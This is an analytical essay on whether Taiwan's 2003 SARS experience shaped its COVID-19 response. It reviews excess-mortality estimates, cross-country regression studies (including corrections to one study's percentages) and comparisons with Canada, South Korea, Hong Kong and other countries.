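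### Excess deaths from 2020 to 2022

Lin, Hsu and colleagues estimated excess mortality by using the trend from 2015 to 2019 to project how many deaths Taiwan would have had without the pandemic. Deaths were 3% below the projection in 2020, 2% above it in 2021 and 10% above it in the first half of 2022. In June 2022 alone, they were 43% above it. Over the two and a half years, Taiwan had about 7,300 excess deaths, or 31 per 100,000 people.

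That total leaves out the second half of 2022, which was also deadly. Taiwan registered about 207,000 deaths in 2022, compared with about 181,000 expected if the projection's slow rise is extended to that year. That puts the excess for the three years at about 24,000 deaths, or roughly 100 per 100,000. This rough figure can be compared with the rates that Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024*, calculated for 34 other countries.

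| Country | Excess deaths per 100,000, 2020 to 2022 |
|---|---|
| New Zealand | −21 |
| Australia | 81 |
| Taiwan (rough estimate) | about 100 |
| Germany | 212 |
| England and Wales | 268 |
| United States | 405 |
| Bulgaria | 1,070 |

Taiwan did much better than most of Europe and the United States, but its record over the whole period was no longer exceptional. Japan's advantage also shrinks when measured by excess deaths. *Demographic Analysis of Mortality Changes Associated With the COVID‐19 Pandemic in Japan* estimates more than 100,000 excess deaths there in 2022, or about 80 per 100,000 people, and fewer than half of them were recorded as COVID-19 deaths.

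Estimates of excess mortality differ mainly because nobody knows how many people would have died without the pandemic. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, explains that some researchers average the deaths from earlier years, while others extend the trend in deaths or use more elaborate models. The choice matters for Taiwan, where the population was ageing and deaths were already rising. Using a plain average of 2015 to 2019 would set the expected number too low and attribute to the pandemic some deaths that ageing would have caused anyway.

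Madden found that the World Health Organization, The Economist and the dataset he used gave similar estimates for the ten countries he compared. Estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, were much higher, and for Denmark up to ten times the others. The countries' rankings hardly changed with the method.

Ending the count earlier also makes a country that delayed its epidemic look better. When Chen, Ye and colleagues extended their count to 2024, Australia's excess mortality rate rose from 81 to 158 per 100,000, while New Zealand's fell to −35.

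### What the delay achieved

Hsieh, Tsai and colleagues suggest that early containment "delayed, rather than averted" Taiwan's epidemic. The delay still mattered a great deal, because a person infected in 2022 was far less likely to die than one infected in 2021. The death rate among confirmed cases was 5.4% in the 2021 outbreak but under 0.2% over the whole pandemic. Better detection of mild infections accounts for some of the difference. But even if officials had found only one infection in five in 2021, the death rate among all infected people that year would have been about 1.1%, still well above 0.2%. Vaccination and a milder variant must explain much of the difference.

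At the American rate, Taiwan would have had about 94,000 excess deaths by the end of 2022, about 70,000 more than the rough estimate above. Containment does not explain all of that difference, because the two populations differ in health and in many other ways. The gap is still very large, and most people in Taiwan also avoided long closures of schools and businesses.

Delay alone did not guarantee a good result. Hong Kong had a severe SARS epidemic in 2003 and also kept COVID-19 deaths low in 2020 and 2021. Omicron then caused 184 excess deaths per 100,000 there in 2022 alone, according to *Comparison of excess deaths and laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 deaths* (Xin, Law and colleagues, 2025).

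### The charge that Taiwan prepared for the last epidemic

Critics argue that Taiwan did too little with the time it had gained. Its system was designed around SARS, which health workers could stamp out, and worked less well against a virus they could not eliminate. Ko said, "We were too successful in the past year." Taiwan Insight's *Taiwan’s ongoing war against Covid-19* (2021) similarly argues that success led Taiwan to keep relying on quarantine, tracing and border controls while it waited for vaccines, but the outbreak came before the vaccines did.

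The comparison with South Korea supports the critics. By the end of 2022, South Korea had recorded far more infections per head than Taiwan but slightly fewer deaths per head. Age can't explain much of the difference, because about 16% of people in each country were 65 or older in 2020. If the same share of people with recorded infections had died in Taiwan as in South Korea, Taiwan would have had about 5,000 fewer deaths, assuming that both countries were equally good at finding infections. Better protection for the oldest people before March 2022 would probably have prevented many of those deaths.

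It is less clear that the experience of SARS caused Taiwan's later problems. SARS ended without a vaccine, so it gave officials no practice in buying one or persuading elderly people to take it. But no law or plan from 2003 required them to discourage rapid tests or shorten quarantine for pilots. Taiwan's success in 2020 better explains those decisions. New Zealand, which had no SARS epidemic, also shut the virus out before letting it in, yet had fewer deaths than expected over the three years, so containment does not have to end with many deaths.

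Both readings can be right, because they concern different periods. Containment saved many lives up to the end of 2021, but poor preparation for its end reversed some of that gain in 2022. The system that grew out of SARS was good at the task it was built for, but it did not ensure that officials would plan for a different one while containment was working.

### After the command center closed

Taiwan closed the CECC on 1 May 2023, after more than three years, and moved COVID-19 from category 5 to category 4. The pandemic has changed the Communicable Disease Control Act much less than SARS did. The Act still provides for a single commander, and legislators still have not set the maximum period for quarantine that the Constitutional Court asked for in 2011.

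The failures of 2003 were easier to fix by law than those of 2021 and 2022, because many of them concerned who could give orders to whom. In an academic review, Hsieh, Tsai and colleagues list slow vaccine purchases, inconsistent communication and the lack of a transition plan among the later problems. The CECC already had the authority to deal with most of these, so preventing them next time depends more on whether Taiwan buys vaccines early, keeps enough trained tracers and decides in advance when it would give up containment than on new legal powers.

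## Statistical studies of SARS experience across countries

Because nobody can observe how Taiwan would have responded to COVID-19 without its SARS experience, several groups of researchers have compared countries that had SARS in 2003 with the majority that did not. They use regression, which estimates how an outcome differs between groups of countries after allowing for other differences, such as wealth and population. Most of the results suggest that SARS experience helped. But only a few places had a serious SARS outbreak, and some of the main study's headline figures are wrong.

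### Google searches in January 2020

In *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, Ru, Yang and Zou (2020) argue that SARS left an "imprint", meaning that an early experience kept shaping behaviour long afterwards. They released the working paper in June 2020 and published a revised version under the same title in *Management Science* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2021).

The first analysis used Google searches made between 20 and 31 January 2020. By then China had confirmed that the virus spread between people, but only 25 of the 178 places in the sample had confirmed a case by 31 January, and none had more than 19. The sample excludes mainland China, which blocks Google. Of the 178 places, 28 had SARS cases in 2003 and ten had SARS deaths.

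Google scores interest in a word from 0 to 100, according to the share of a place's searches that contain it. The average score for "SARS" was 2.6. Ru and colleagues found that places with SARS deaths scored 14.4 points higher than the others, after controlling for GDP, population, local COVID-19 cases and trade with China. For "coronavirus", the average was 9.2 and the difference was 17.1 points. Places with any SARS cases also scored higher, by 5.8 points for "SARS" and 11.0 points for "coronavirus". The differences were about the same or slightly larger when the researchers compared places on the same continent.

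This is fairly good evidence that people still remembered SARS after 17 years. It also helps show whether Taiwan's public was cautious in early 2020 because of SARS or because the news from Wuhan was frightening, a question that Taiwan's own data left open. The same news reached the whole world, so the news alone cannot explain why people in some places paid more attention than others.

The search scores are crude, however. Ru and colleagues entered a zero wherever Google had too little data. At least a quarter of the places have a zero for "SARS", and about three-quarters score 1 or less. Some zeros may reflect few internet users rather than a lack of interest. The scores also probably understate interest in parts of Asia, because people searching in Chinese or Thai would often have used another word for the coronavirus.

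Search data also don't show whether people acted against the virus. In the published version, which comes closer to measuring behaviour, Ru and colleagues report that early attention was associated with deeper stock market falls in countries with SARS experience, and that people in those countries complied more with social distancing rules.

### How cases led to closures

In the second part of the study, Ru and colleagues used a University of Oxford database to track six government policies in 142 countries from 1 January to 10 May 2020. They examined how strongly governments responded to a rise in confirmed cases, and whether the response was stronger in countries where people had died of SARS.

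They used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for studying how long it takes for something to happen. In this case it estimates the rate at which governments that have not yet closed their schools do so on a given day. For a country *t* days after its first confirmed case, the model is:

rate = baseline(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*L* + *b*₂*LS* + *b*₃*S* + controls)

*L* is the natural logarithm of one plus the number of confirmed cases so far. *S* is 1 for a country that had SARS deaths and 0 for any other. The controls are GDP, population, trade with China and continent.

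For school closures, *b*₁ is 0.602 and *b*₂ is 0.738. *L* rises by one unit when cases grow about 2.7-fold. That much growth multiplies the daily rate of closure by e^0.602, or 1.83, in a country without SARS deaths, where only *b*₁ applies, and by e^1.340, or 3.82, in a country with SARS deaths, where both coefficients apply. Each doubling of cases therefore raised the daily rate by about 52% in countries without SARS deaths and 153% in countries with them.

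The working paper mistakenly describes this difference as "114.51% higher". Ru and colleagues divided e^0.738, which is 2.09, by 1.83, but 2.09 is already the ratio between the two groups (3.82 divided by 1.83). The multiplier is therefore 109% larger in countries with SARS deaths. The error is small for schools but considerably larger for some of the other policies. The table shows all six differences, recalculated from the paper's coefficients.

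| Policy | Multiplier without SARS deaths | Multiplier with SARS deaths | Difference | Working paper's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing schools | 1.83 | 3.82 | 109% | 115% |
| Closing workplaces | 1.39 | 3.78 | 172% | 195% |
| Cancelling public events | 2.08 | 2.82 | 36% | 65% |
| Restricting gatherings | 1.17 | 1.62 | 39% | 119% |
| Restricting movement within the country | 1.49 | 2.78 | 87% | 126% |
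| Restricting international travel | 1.23 | 2.15 | 75% | 143% |

The working paper's figure for gatherings is about three times the correct one, and its figure for travel is nearly twice the correct one. With the correction, all six differences are still positive and statistically significant, so the general finding still holds. The abstract of the published version gives no percentages.

### What the policy model misses

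The finding is also limited because the working paper does not report *b*₃. The second coefficient measures how steeply the rate of closure rose as cases grew, but which group was quicker at a given number of cases also depends on *b*₃. If *b*₃ were −3, for example, governments with SARS experience would have been slower to close schools until they had about 57 cases, and faster after that. The reported coefficients therefore show that these governments reacted more sharply to growing case counts, but do not establish that they acted sooner.

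The model also measures time from a country's first confirmed case, which for Taiwan was on 21 January. It therefore leaves out the flight checks, the visit to Wuhan and the listing of the disease in category 5, which all came earlier. The analysis of school closures also excludes governments that closed schools before they had any cases, even though they responded fastest.

The model counts only the strictest form of each policy. Schools count as closed only if they are closed at every level, and travel counts as restricted only if the government bans arrivals from everywhere or shuts the border completely. Taiwan's ban on most Chinese nationals in early February, one of its most expensive early measures, would not count. The model is a poor guide to places that kept infections low with tracing and selective border controls, because it treats a government that never needed to close workplaces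 the same as one that was too slow to close them.

Part of the apparent effect of SARS may also come from when the virus arrived. Nine of the ten places with SARS deaths had found their first COVID-19 case by the end of January. Most countries found theirs in late February or March, when governments around the world were closing schools, sometimes after only a few local cases. In those countries the date probably influenced closures more than the case count did, which would weaken the statistical link between cases and closures. The model includes days since the first case but does not control for the calendar date.

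The group with SARS deaths is also very mixed. The WHO figures that Ru and colleagues use list 299 deaths in Hong Kong, 43 in Canada, 37 in Taiwan and 33 in Singapore. Vietnam had five, and Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, France and South Africa had one or two each. South Africa's only SARS patient died, so it is in the same group as Hong Kong, which had 1,755 cases. That one death in 2003 seems unlikely to have changed how the South African government reacted to an epidemic 17 years later. The United States had 27 cases but no deaths, so it is in the same group as countries that had no cases.

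Ru and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that Asian countries reacted faster simply because they were close to China. They reran the model without Asia and found the same pattern for all six policies. But outside Asia only Canada, France and South Africa had SARS deaths, so the result depends on three countries at most. For schools, *b*₂ rises from 0.738 to 2.405, which would make the multiplier 11 times larger in those three countries than elsewhere. An effect that large is more likely to reflect their particular circumstances in March 2020 than the memory of SARS. The reported statistical significance adds little support, because the usual methods for calculating it work badly when one of the groups has only three countries.

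The results are weaker when the comparison uses the larger group of all places with SARS cases. Four of the six differences remain significant, and most are smaller. Ru and colleagues interpret this as a sign that SARS deaths had a stronger lasting effect than cases. The result for restrictions on gatherings does not fit that interpretation, because SARS cases had a larger effect on them than deaths did.

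### Counting infections

Ru and colleagues report in their working paper that, from 11 March to 11 May 2020, countries with SARS deaths had on average 59.2% fewer confirmed COVID-19 cases per head than other countries, and 24.6% fewer deaths per confirmed case. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the two measures were 59.2% and 24.6% higher in the countries without SARS deaths. These statements are not equivalent, because if one group has 59.2% fewer cases per head, the other has about 145% more. The averages also do not control for other differences between countries, and Ru and colleagues call them only suggestive. The abstract of the published version contains no claim about infections or deaths.

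A regression across 94 countries compared those that had been exposed to SARS or to Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease first identified in 2012, with those that had not. It controlled for factors including national income, population density, testing policy and type of government. In the 30 days after their first case, the exposed countries had 225.6 fewer confirmed COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people (95% confidence interval 35.4 to 415.8 fewer). The interval excludes zero, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because the upper end is almost 12 times the lower end.

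Even the central estimate is hard to believe as stated. A chart by Ru and colleagues shows that countries without SARS deaths averaged fewer than 100 confirmed cases per 100,000 people in May 2020. SARS experience could hardly have prevented more than twice that many in the first 30 days, as the estimate implies. The estimate may actually be in cases per million, which would make the reduction about 23 per 100,000.

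The 30-day window causes a more serious problem. Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States all had at least one SARS case in 2003, so they would count as experienced. All four had found their first COVID-19 case by the start of February, so their windows ended by early March, before their epidemics surged. On this measure, some of the countries that suffered most in the spring of 2020 look like successes. A country that found its first case in March was measured during the worst weeks, when many more travellers were infected. The controls do not include the date of the first case, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of SARS experience from that of an early first case.

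The same regression found 425 more cases in "full democracies" than in authoritarian states, nearly twice the effect of SARS or MERS. Many full democracies are rich countries in western Europe, where the virus spread early and laboratories could detect it. Their form of government may have had little to do with the difference, and the coefficient for SARS and MERS could be just as misleading.

Another regression avoids the 30-day window by covering weekly infections and deaths in 91 countries during 2020. Its 21 national characteristics include the number of SARS cases in 2003. More SARS cases were associated with fewer COVID-19 infections and deaths, and SARS experience was among the five characteristics that best explained differences in infections. Mainland China may account for much of this association, since it had about two-thirds of the world's SARS cases and reported few COVID-19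 infections after the spring of 2020. The analysis also has only about four countries per characteristic. Its findings that religious diversity reduces infections and that happiness increases them are reasons to be careful with its other results.

### Preparedness scores

SARS is thought to have helped Taiwan partly by prompting it to create laws, plans and organisations for handling epidemics. If these helped, other countries that had them should also have done better against COVID-19, whatever their reason for creating them. Researchers can test this with preparedness scores drawn up before or during the pandemic. The two best known sources are the WHO's Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review of a country's defences against epidemics, and the Global Health Security Index, which uses public information to score 195 countries from 0 to 100.

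The largest study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators in The Lancet, compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. It estimated total infections, including those no laboratory had confirmed, and the share of infected people who died. It adjusted infection rates for factors that governments could not quickly change, such as season, altitude, income and population density, and adjusted death rates among the infected for age and general health. It then tested 28 other indicators, one at a time. Neither preparedness score had a meaningful association with either outcome.

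The collaborators estimate that about five in every 1,000 people in Taiwan had been infected by the end of September 2021, compared with 433 in every 1,000 worldwide. Adjusting for altitude, climate, income and crowding raises Taiwan's figure only to seven, so these factors do not explain its low rate.

One of those background factors, called previous exposure to betacoronaviruses (the group that includes the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19), is the average number of bat species in a country that can carry such viruses. The rationale is that people who live near these bats may have some immunity from earlier infections. A country with many such bat species would score high even if it had never had a SARS patient. The factor accounts for 2.1% of the variation in infections, but it does not measure whether governments or the public learned from SARS.

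Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a more favourable conclusion about preparedness. They pointed out that well-prepared countries tend to count deaths more completely and have older populations, both of which raise their reported death rates. To adjust for this, they took estimates of excess mortality in 183 countries for 2020 and 2021, and divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate.

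Better-prepared countries tended weakly to have more excess deaths before the correction for age (correlation 0.11), but tended to have fewer after it (correlation −0.39). After a further adjustment for income, each five-point increase on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a worldwide average of 1.79.

But this result depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Ledesma and colleagues took theirs from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), whose figures Madden found to be much higher than other estimates. When Ledesma and colleagues used the WHO's or The Economist's estimates, the association with the index disappeared. Those estimates rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, so they may miss deaths in countries with poor records, and those countries are often badly prepared. For countries without good death records, the IHME's model has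 to predict deaths partly from other national characteristics. If these overlap with what the index measures, the model could create some of the association. Bell and Nuzzo, who co-wrote the study, also helped to write the index.

The parts of the index are more informative than the total. The part with the strongest link to low mortality was "risk environment", which includes effective government, inequality and infrastructure. It was also the only part whose association held with the other two sets of death estimates. Little of what it measures is specific to epidemics. The item that most resembles Taiwan's command center is "emergency response operation", and its correlation with mortality was −0.03, or practically zero. The item on investigating cases had a somewhat stronger correlation, at −0.18. A command center may still help when people use it well, but simply having one was barely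 associated with lower mortality.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, to avoid using modelled death counts. Across all 59, higher scores on the index were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the association was weak from 2022 onwards. Among advanced economies alone, and among emerging economies alone, the association was not statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies have higher scores and had fewer excess deaths in the first two years, so much of the overall pattern comes from the gap between the two groups.

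This does not show that preparedness is useless. Dividing 59 countries into two groups leaves few in each, with less variation in their scores, so a modest effect could easily fail to reach significance. The sample also leaves out most poor countries, where differences in basic capacity may matter more. But the non-significant result, together with the sensitivity of the 2023 result, suggests that the index mostly measures how rich and well governed a country is.

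### Trust

In the Lancet study, trust in government, trust in other people, and less corruption did predict lower infection rates. Trust in other people, measured by the share who agree that "most people can be trusted", accounted for 16.5% of the variation in infections, and trust in government for 7.4%. According to *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, the world might have had 40% fewer infections if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in other people, or 13% fewer if every country had at least its level of trust in government. The collaborators stress that these estimates hold only if trust causes the difference.

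Trust could plausibly matter, because people who trust the authorities and each other are more likely to follow rules and accept vaccines. Among middle-income and high-income countries, those with more trust had higher vaccination rates. But the collaborators tested each indicator separately, so the link may partly reflect other features of trusting societies, such as competent government. Some of the surveys also date from 2020 or 2021, when governments might already have gained trust by handling the pandemic well.

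The association between trust and mortality also depends on the kind of trust measured. Ledesma and colleagues found that public confidence in government was associated with lower mortality even after adjusting for income, but trust in the government's medical advice was not, although one would expect it to matter more in an epidemic.

Trust and experience of SARS are compatible explanations. A government that had learned from SARS would still have needed people to cooperate with quarantine, and public trust would have helped little if officials had ignored the first reports from Wuhan. But none of these studies examines whether SARS changed how much people trusted their governments, or whether SARS experience still predicts a better response after controlling for trust. They therefore do not rule out that Taiwan would have done nearly as well with an equally trusting public and no experience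 of SARS.

### Four large outbreaks

Outside mainland China, only Hong Kong, Taiwan, Canada and Singapore had more than 200 SARS cases. Vietnam came next with 63. If SARS changed governments because it filled hospitals and killed doctors and nurses, it should have had the most effect in these four places, but four are too few for a regression to show much. All of them are rich, and three are small Asian territories with close ties to China and few points of entry. Researchers cannot use a statistical model to determine whether they reacted quickly because of SARS or because of other things they had in common.

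Adding more countries gives a more precise picture of how countries without SARS behaved, but it provides no more examples of countries with a serious SARS outbreak. Comparing places within the same continent, as Ru and colleagues do, helps only a little, because Asia includes countries as different as Singapore and Yemen. A better statistical design would measure the size of each SARS outbreak relative to the population, account for the date, and include what governments did before their first case, but it would still have only four large outbreaks to study.

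These comparisons could also understate the effect of SARS. Countries that SARS did not reach in 2003 could still learn from those it did, and the International Health Regulations, which governments revised partly because of SARS, apply far beyond the places that had cases. If SARS made every country somewhat better prepared, comparing countries with and without outbreaks would miss that shared benefit.

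With so few countries to compare, each one matters more than usual. A country that matched Taiwan's early results without having had SARS, or that had a bad SARS outbreak and then reacted slowly in 2020, would be stronger evidence against the usual explanation than any coefficient in these studies is for it.

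## Countries with and without SARS experience

Individual countries' records can test whether an epidemic like SARS was necessary or sufficient for an early response to COVID-19. It was not necessary if any country responded early without having had one, and SARS was not sufficient if any country that suffered badly in 2003 was slow to respond in 2020.

A government can respond early by the calendar, as Taiwan did when it began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, or early in its own epidemic, by acting while it has few infections, even if that is in March. The death rates in this section, including Taiwan's 0.3, are confirmed COVID-19 deaths per million people by the end of 2020, rounded from official counts.

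### Hong Kong, Singapore and Vietnam

Hong Kong had the deadliest SARS outbreak outside mainland China. Fung (2020) reports in *From SARS to COVID-19* that the city then built an infectious disease block, put isolation facilities in every acute hospital and stocked public hospitals with enough protective equipment for three months of a SARS-like epidemic. It also wrote a three-tier response plan and rehearsed it every year. On 3 January 2020, officials stepped up temperature checks on arrivals from Wuhan, and on 25 January they moved to the plan's top tier. Residents readily wore masks in public.

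The stockpile still ran down quickly, and in February Hong Kong could not buy more because Chinese factories had shut. Even so, Hong Kong had recorded only four deaths by 14 April. Later waves brought its death rate to 20 per million by the end of the year.

Singapore lost 33 people to SARS and opened a 330-bed national center for infectious diseases in 2019. It began checking travellers from Wuhan on 3 January 2020 and traced its first clusters well. In April the virus spread through the crowded dormitories that housed some 300,000 migrant workers, and dormitory residents accounted for more than 90% of the infections Singapore recorded that year. The country's death rate was only 5 per million, largely because the workers were young.

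Vietnam was the first country to contain SARS, and most of its 63 cases were linked to one hospital in Hanoi. Bird flu killed dozens of Vietnamese over the following decade, and Vietnam passed a law on infectious diseases in 2007. It tightened health checks at its borders in early January 2020 and suspended flights to and from China on 1 February. It recorded 35 COVID-19 deaths in a population of 97 million, or 0.4 per million. If SARS shaped this response, a country can learn from an epidemic it contained successfully as well as from a disaster like Taiwan's.

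All three places are also close to China, however, which may have given them another reason to act early. Thailand had only two SARS deaths, and researchers disagree about whether to count it as experienced. *The heterogeneity of the COVID-19 pandemic and national responses* (Chen and Assefa) describes it as a victim of the epidemics of 2003 and 2015, while *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies* (Tran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) puts it with New Zealand among places with little or no experience. Yet Thailand also began checking passengers from Wuhan on 3 January, found the first case outside China ten days later, and ended the year with about one death per million. Heavy travel from Wuhan may have been reason enough for Thailand to act.

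### South Korea before and after MERS

South Korea had three SARS cases and no deaths. In 2007, after the WHO had urged governments to plan for pandemics, the country created a division for health emergencies. Its national plan provided for a central team that could start work while a new disease was still abroad.

That plan failed in 2015, when a traveller brought MERS from the Middle East. The disease infected 186 people, killed 38 and spread through 17 hospitals. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* (Witek and Schwartz, 2022) describes the reforms that followed, which the government set out as 48 tasks. Legislators let health officials trace patients through card payments, phone locations and security cameras, overriding parts of the privacy law. In 2017 the disease control agency began work on a general test for coronaviruses, which it adapted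 to the new virus in January 2020.

South Korean officials stepped up checks on arrivals from Wuhan on 3 January 2020. By the end of the month, 18 sites could run a six-hour test, and a month later laboratories were running 10,000 tests a day. The idea for drive-through testing came from a 2018 discussion of how to hand out antidotes after a bioterrorist attack. In February, a church in the city of Daegu became the center of the largest outbreak outside China at the time. South Korea brought it under control without a national lockdown and kept its borders open to most countries. Its COVID-19 death rate for 2020 was 18 per million.

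South Korea provides some of the best evidence that a bad epidemic can change a country, because we can compare the same country before and after one. Witek and Schwartz also credit Confucian culture and trust in authority, but South Koreans had the same culture in 2015. Witek and Schwartz acknowledge having less evidence on South Korea than on the United States and Canada, which journalists had investigated more, so some Korean lapses may have gone unreported.

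### Mainland China

SARS infected more than 5,000 people in mainland China and killed about 350. SMU City Perspectives' *Before COVID-19, there was SARS* describes the reforms that followed, including a constitutional provision for states of emergency, a national emergency law in 2007 and an emergency office in the cabinet. The government also replaced reporting by post and fax with a system that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly.

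In *Initial Public-Health Emergency Response to SARS and COVID-19 Pandemics in Mainland China*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured the time from the first identified case to each step of the response.

| Step completed | SARS | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital reports to the local authorities | Day 19 | Day 19 |
| Chinese CDC isolates and sequences the virus | Day 118 | Day 31 |
| The central government imposes national measures | Day 127 | Day 44 |

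Scientists identified the COVID-19 virus far sooner than they had identified the SARS virus in 2003, but by Zhu and colleagues' count, the first report took 19 days in both outbreaks. They start the SARS count on 15 December 2002, although a hospital in Foshan had documented a case on 16 November. Counting from that case, the first SARS report took 48 days, so reporting may have improved. Nineteen days was still slow for a system built to catch this kind of disease. In an earlier comparison, the same group found that China's response to H7N9 bird flu in 2013 had been five days faster than its response to COVID-19.

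Zhu and colleagues blame poor training and an inadequate reporting system, and note that the authorities in Wuhan punished doctors who tried to warn others. A direct reporting line to Beijing is of little use when local officials fear bad news and staff can get into trouble for sharing it. China did have the capacity to respond, locking down Wuhan on 23 January and reporting 3 deaths per million people by the end of the year. It had improved its laboratories and its ability to impose controls because of SARS, but it still did not disclose the outbreak early.

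### What Canada's SARS inquiries recommended

Canada is the hardest case for the usual explanation that experience with SARS prepared countries for COVID-19. SARS killed 44 people there, nearly all in the Toronto area. It spread first through four hospitals and then mainly on one ward of a fifth. In 2020 Canada had about 410 COVID-19 deaths per million, more than a thousand times Taiwan's rate.

In October 2003, a national committee under David Naylor, then dean of medicine at the University of Toronto, recommended a federal public health agency led by a chief public health officer. *Mobilization of science advice by the Canadian federal government* names this recommendation as the main reason the Public Health Agency of Canada was created in September 2004. The committee also called for a national system for tracking outbreaks, enough negative-pressure rooms in every hospital and, according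 to University of Toronto Magazine, a plan for sharing costs with the provinces.

Ontario held its own inquiry under Justice Archie Campbell. According to *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, the inquiry's most important lesson was the precautionary principle, that officials should protect people before scientists are certain how a disease spreads. Both inquiries called for large stockpiles of protective equipment.

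### What was still in place in 2020

The federal and Ontario governments built stockpiles after SARS and then neglected them. Witek and Schwartz cite a 2010 audit that found federal officials unsure what their stockpile contained. Annual spending on warehouse leases fell from C$7.7 million in 2010–11 to C$2.5 million in 2019. When officials closed one warehouse that year, they threw away two million expired N95 masks. Ontario had set aside no money to replace expired stock, according to Schulich School of Medicine & Dentistry's *What Canada learned (and didn’t learn) from the SARS pandemic*. The national influenza plan emphasised antiviral drugs over masks. SARS had affected too few countries to disrupt the world's supply, so Canadians did not learn from it that masks might become impossible to buy. Taiwan's stockpile was also small, but Taiwan could requisition masks from its own factories.

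Canada's early-warning service, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, predates SARS. Its analysts and software have searched the world's news for outbreaks since 1997. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Pandemic Preparedness, Surveillance, and Border Control Measures* (2021) found that the network sent 21 to 61 alerts a year from 2015 to 2018. In 2018 the Public Health Agency of Canada began to require senior managers' approval for alerts, and the network sent one in 2019 and one in 2020, neither about COVID-19.

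The missing alert probably made little difference inside Canada. On 31 December 2019 the network's daily report linked to an article about the pneumonia in China, and on 2 January the chief public health officer emailed her counterparts across the country. Canadian officials learned of the outbreak on the same day as Taiwanese officials but did much less about it. Canada began screening at three airports on 22 January, five days after the United States, though the delay is partly excused because Canada had no direct flights from Wuhan.

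The agency's risk assessments help explain why nobody hurried. It produced five between January and mid-March, and rated the virus's impact as low in all but the last, on 16 March. The method was still in a pilot phase and covered only the risk at the time of each assessment. Canada's guidance called for a forecast of an epidemic's effects if it reached the country, but the agency never made one. Two of its emergency plans dated from 2013 and 2016, and officials had scheduled the first full exercise of a newer national plan for 2020.

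Canada had also long had trouble collecting outbreak data. Federal auditors had asked for common reporting standards in 1999, 2002 and 2008. By 2016 an agreement with the provinces was in force, but the parties had not approved the annex on basic details such as symptoms and hospital admission. From February to June 2020, only 4% of case reports reached the agency within 24 hours as requested, and by July only 10% of the forms gave symptoms, date of onset and risk factors. Federal staff copied and pasted the files by hand. Think Global Health reported that laboratories in Ontario were still faxing results to local health units. Taiwan's insurer had added travel histories to patients' records within days. Canadian auditors had identified the weakness four years before SARS, and the epidemic did not lead anyone to fix it.

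The Canadian federal government's powers were strong only at the border. Under the Quarantine Act, the cabinet could close the border to foreigners and order every arriving traveller into quarantine, and it did both in March 2020. The provinces ran health care and held the data. In 2008 auditors had told the Public Health Agency of Canada to check whether it needed more legal authority to collect those data, and in 2021 they found no evidence that it had done so. Taiwan's commander could give orders to local governments, whereas the Canadian agency mostly had to ask the provinces to cooperate. The agency also made limited use of the powers it had, and for two-thirds of incoming travellers it did not know whether they had obeyed the quarantine order.

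Witek and Schwartz explain Canada's decline by "atrophy of vigilance", a theory that precautions begin to slacken within a year or two of a disaster and have largely lapsed within a decade unless a similar disaster occurs. This fits Canada, but Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore went just as long without SARS and stayed more alert, probably in part because of repeated bird flu scares in the region. Witek and Schwartz also argue that Canada's agency lacked independence from politicians. A 2014 change in the law took control of the agency's staff and budget away from the chief public health officer. But Taiwan CDC is part of a ministry too, so independence can't be essential.

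### The case that SARS helped Canada

Naylor himself thought Canada had learned the lessons of SARS. In an interview for *Canada and COVID-19* (Webster, 2020), he said the federal government had responded "in some concrete way" to about 80% of his committee's recommendations. *The Lancet* published the interview on 19 March, when Canada had only a few hundred known cases. The figure is Naylor's own estimate, and responding to a recommendation can fall well short of implementing it. *COVID-19 in Canada*, however, later repeated the figure as the share of recommendations "implemented".

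Hospitals and laboratories provide better evidence for his view. Hospitals had trained staff in infection control and kept up respiratory precautions that were rare elsewhere, and Toronto's Sunnybrook hospital had detailed isolation procedures ready for the country's first patient. Provinces had strengthened their public health laboratories, and at a critical early point Canada was testing at five times the American rate, according to the Schulich School of Medicine & Dentistry. Canada also locked down at about the same time as several American states, when it had far fewer cases per head. Its COVID-19 death rate for 2020 was less than half that of the United States.

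Mario Possamai, a senior adviser to Ontario's SARS inquiry, reached the opposite conclusion. His report, covered in Global News' *Canada failed to learn lessons from SARS in order to combat coronavirus*, accused the authorities of putting health workers at risk. He repeated the criticism in CTV News' *SARS vs. COVID-19* when Ontario recorded its millionth case. Naylor and Possamai were each judging how governments had treated an inquiry he had worked on, but Possamai knew how the first wave had turned out.

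The two views partly concern different places. SARS had spread in Canadian hospitals, so officials prepared hospitals, and most hospitals coped in the first wave. More than 80% of the deaths in that wave were in care homes, which SARS had barely touched and which received none of the extra resources. By late April 2020 the armed forces had sent more than 1,600 people to help in care homes. Hong Kong, by contrast, had required every nursing home to appoint an infection-control practitioner and keep a month's supply of protective equipment. Ashleigh Tuite, an epidemiologist quoted by Think Global Health, said the experience of SARS had led Canadians "to look for something to be like SARS".

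### Australia and New Zealand

Experience with SARS appears useful when Canada is compared with the United States, but not when it is compared with Australia. In *COVID-19 and SARS*, Sue Matthews, a chief nurse in Ontario during SARS, calls the Australian and Canadian public health systems very similar. Both countries are rich federations whose states or provinces run hospitals. Australia had six SARS cases and no deaths, yet its COVID-19 death rate in 2020 was 35 per million, less than a tenth of Canada's.

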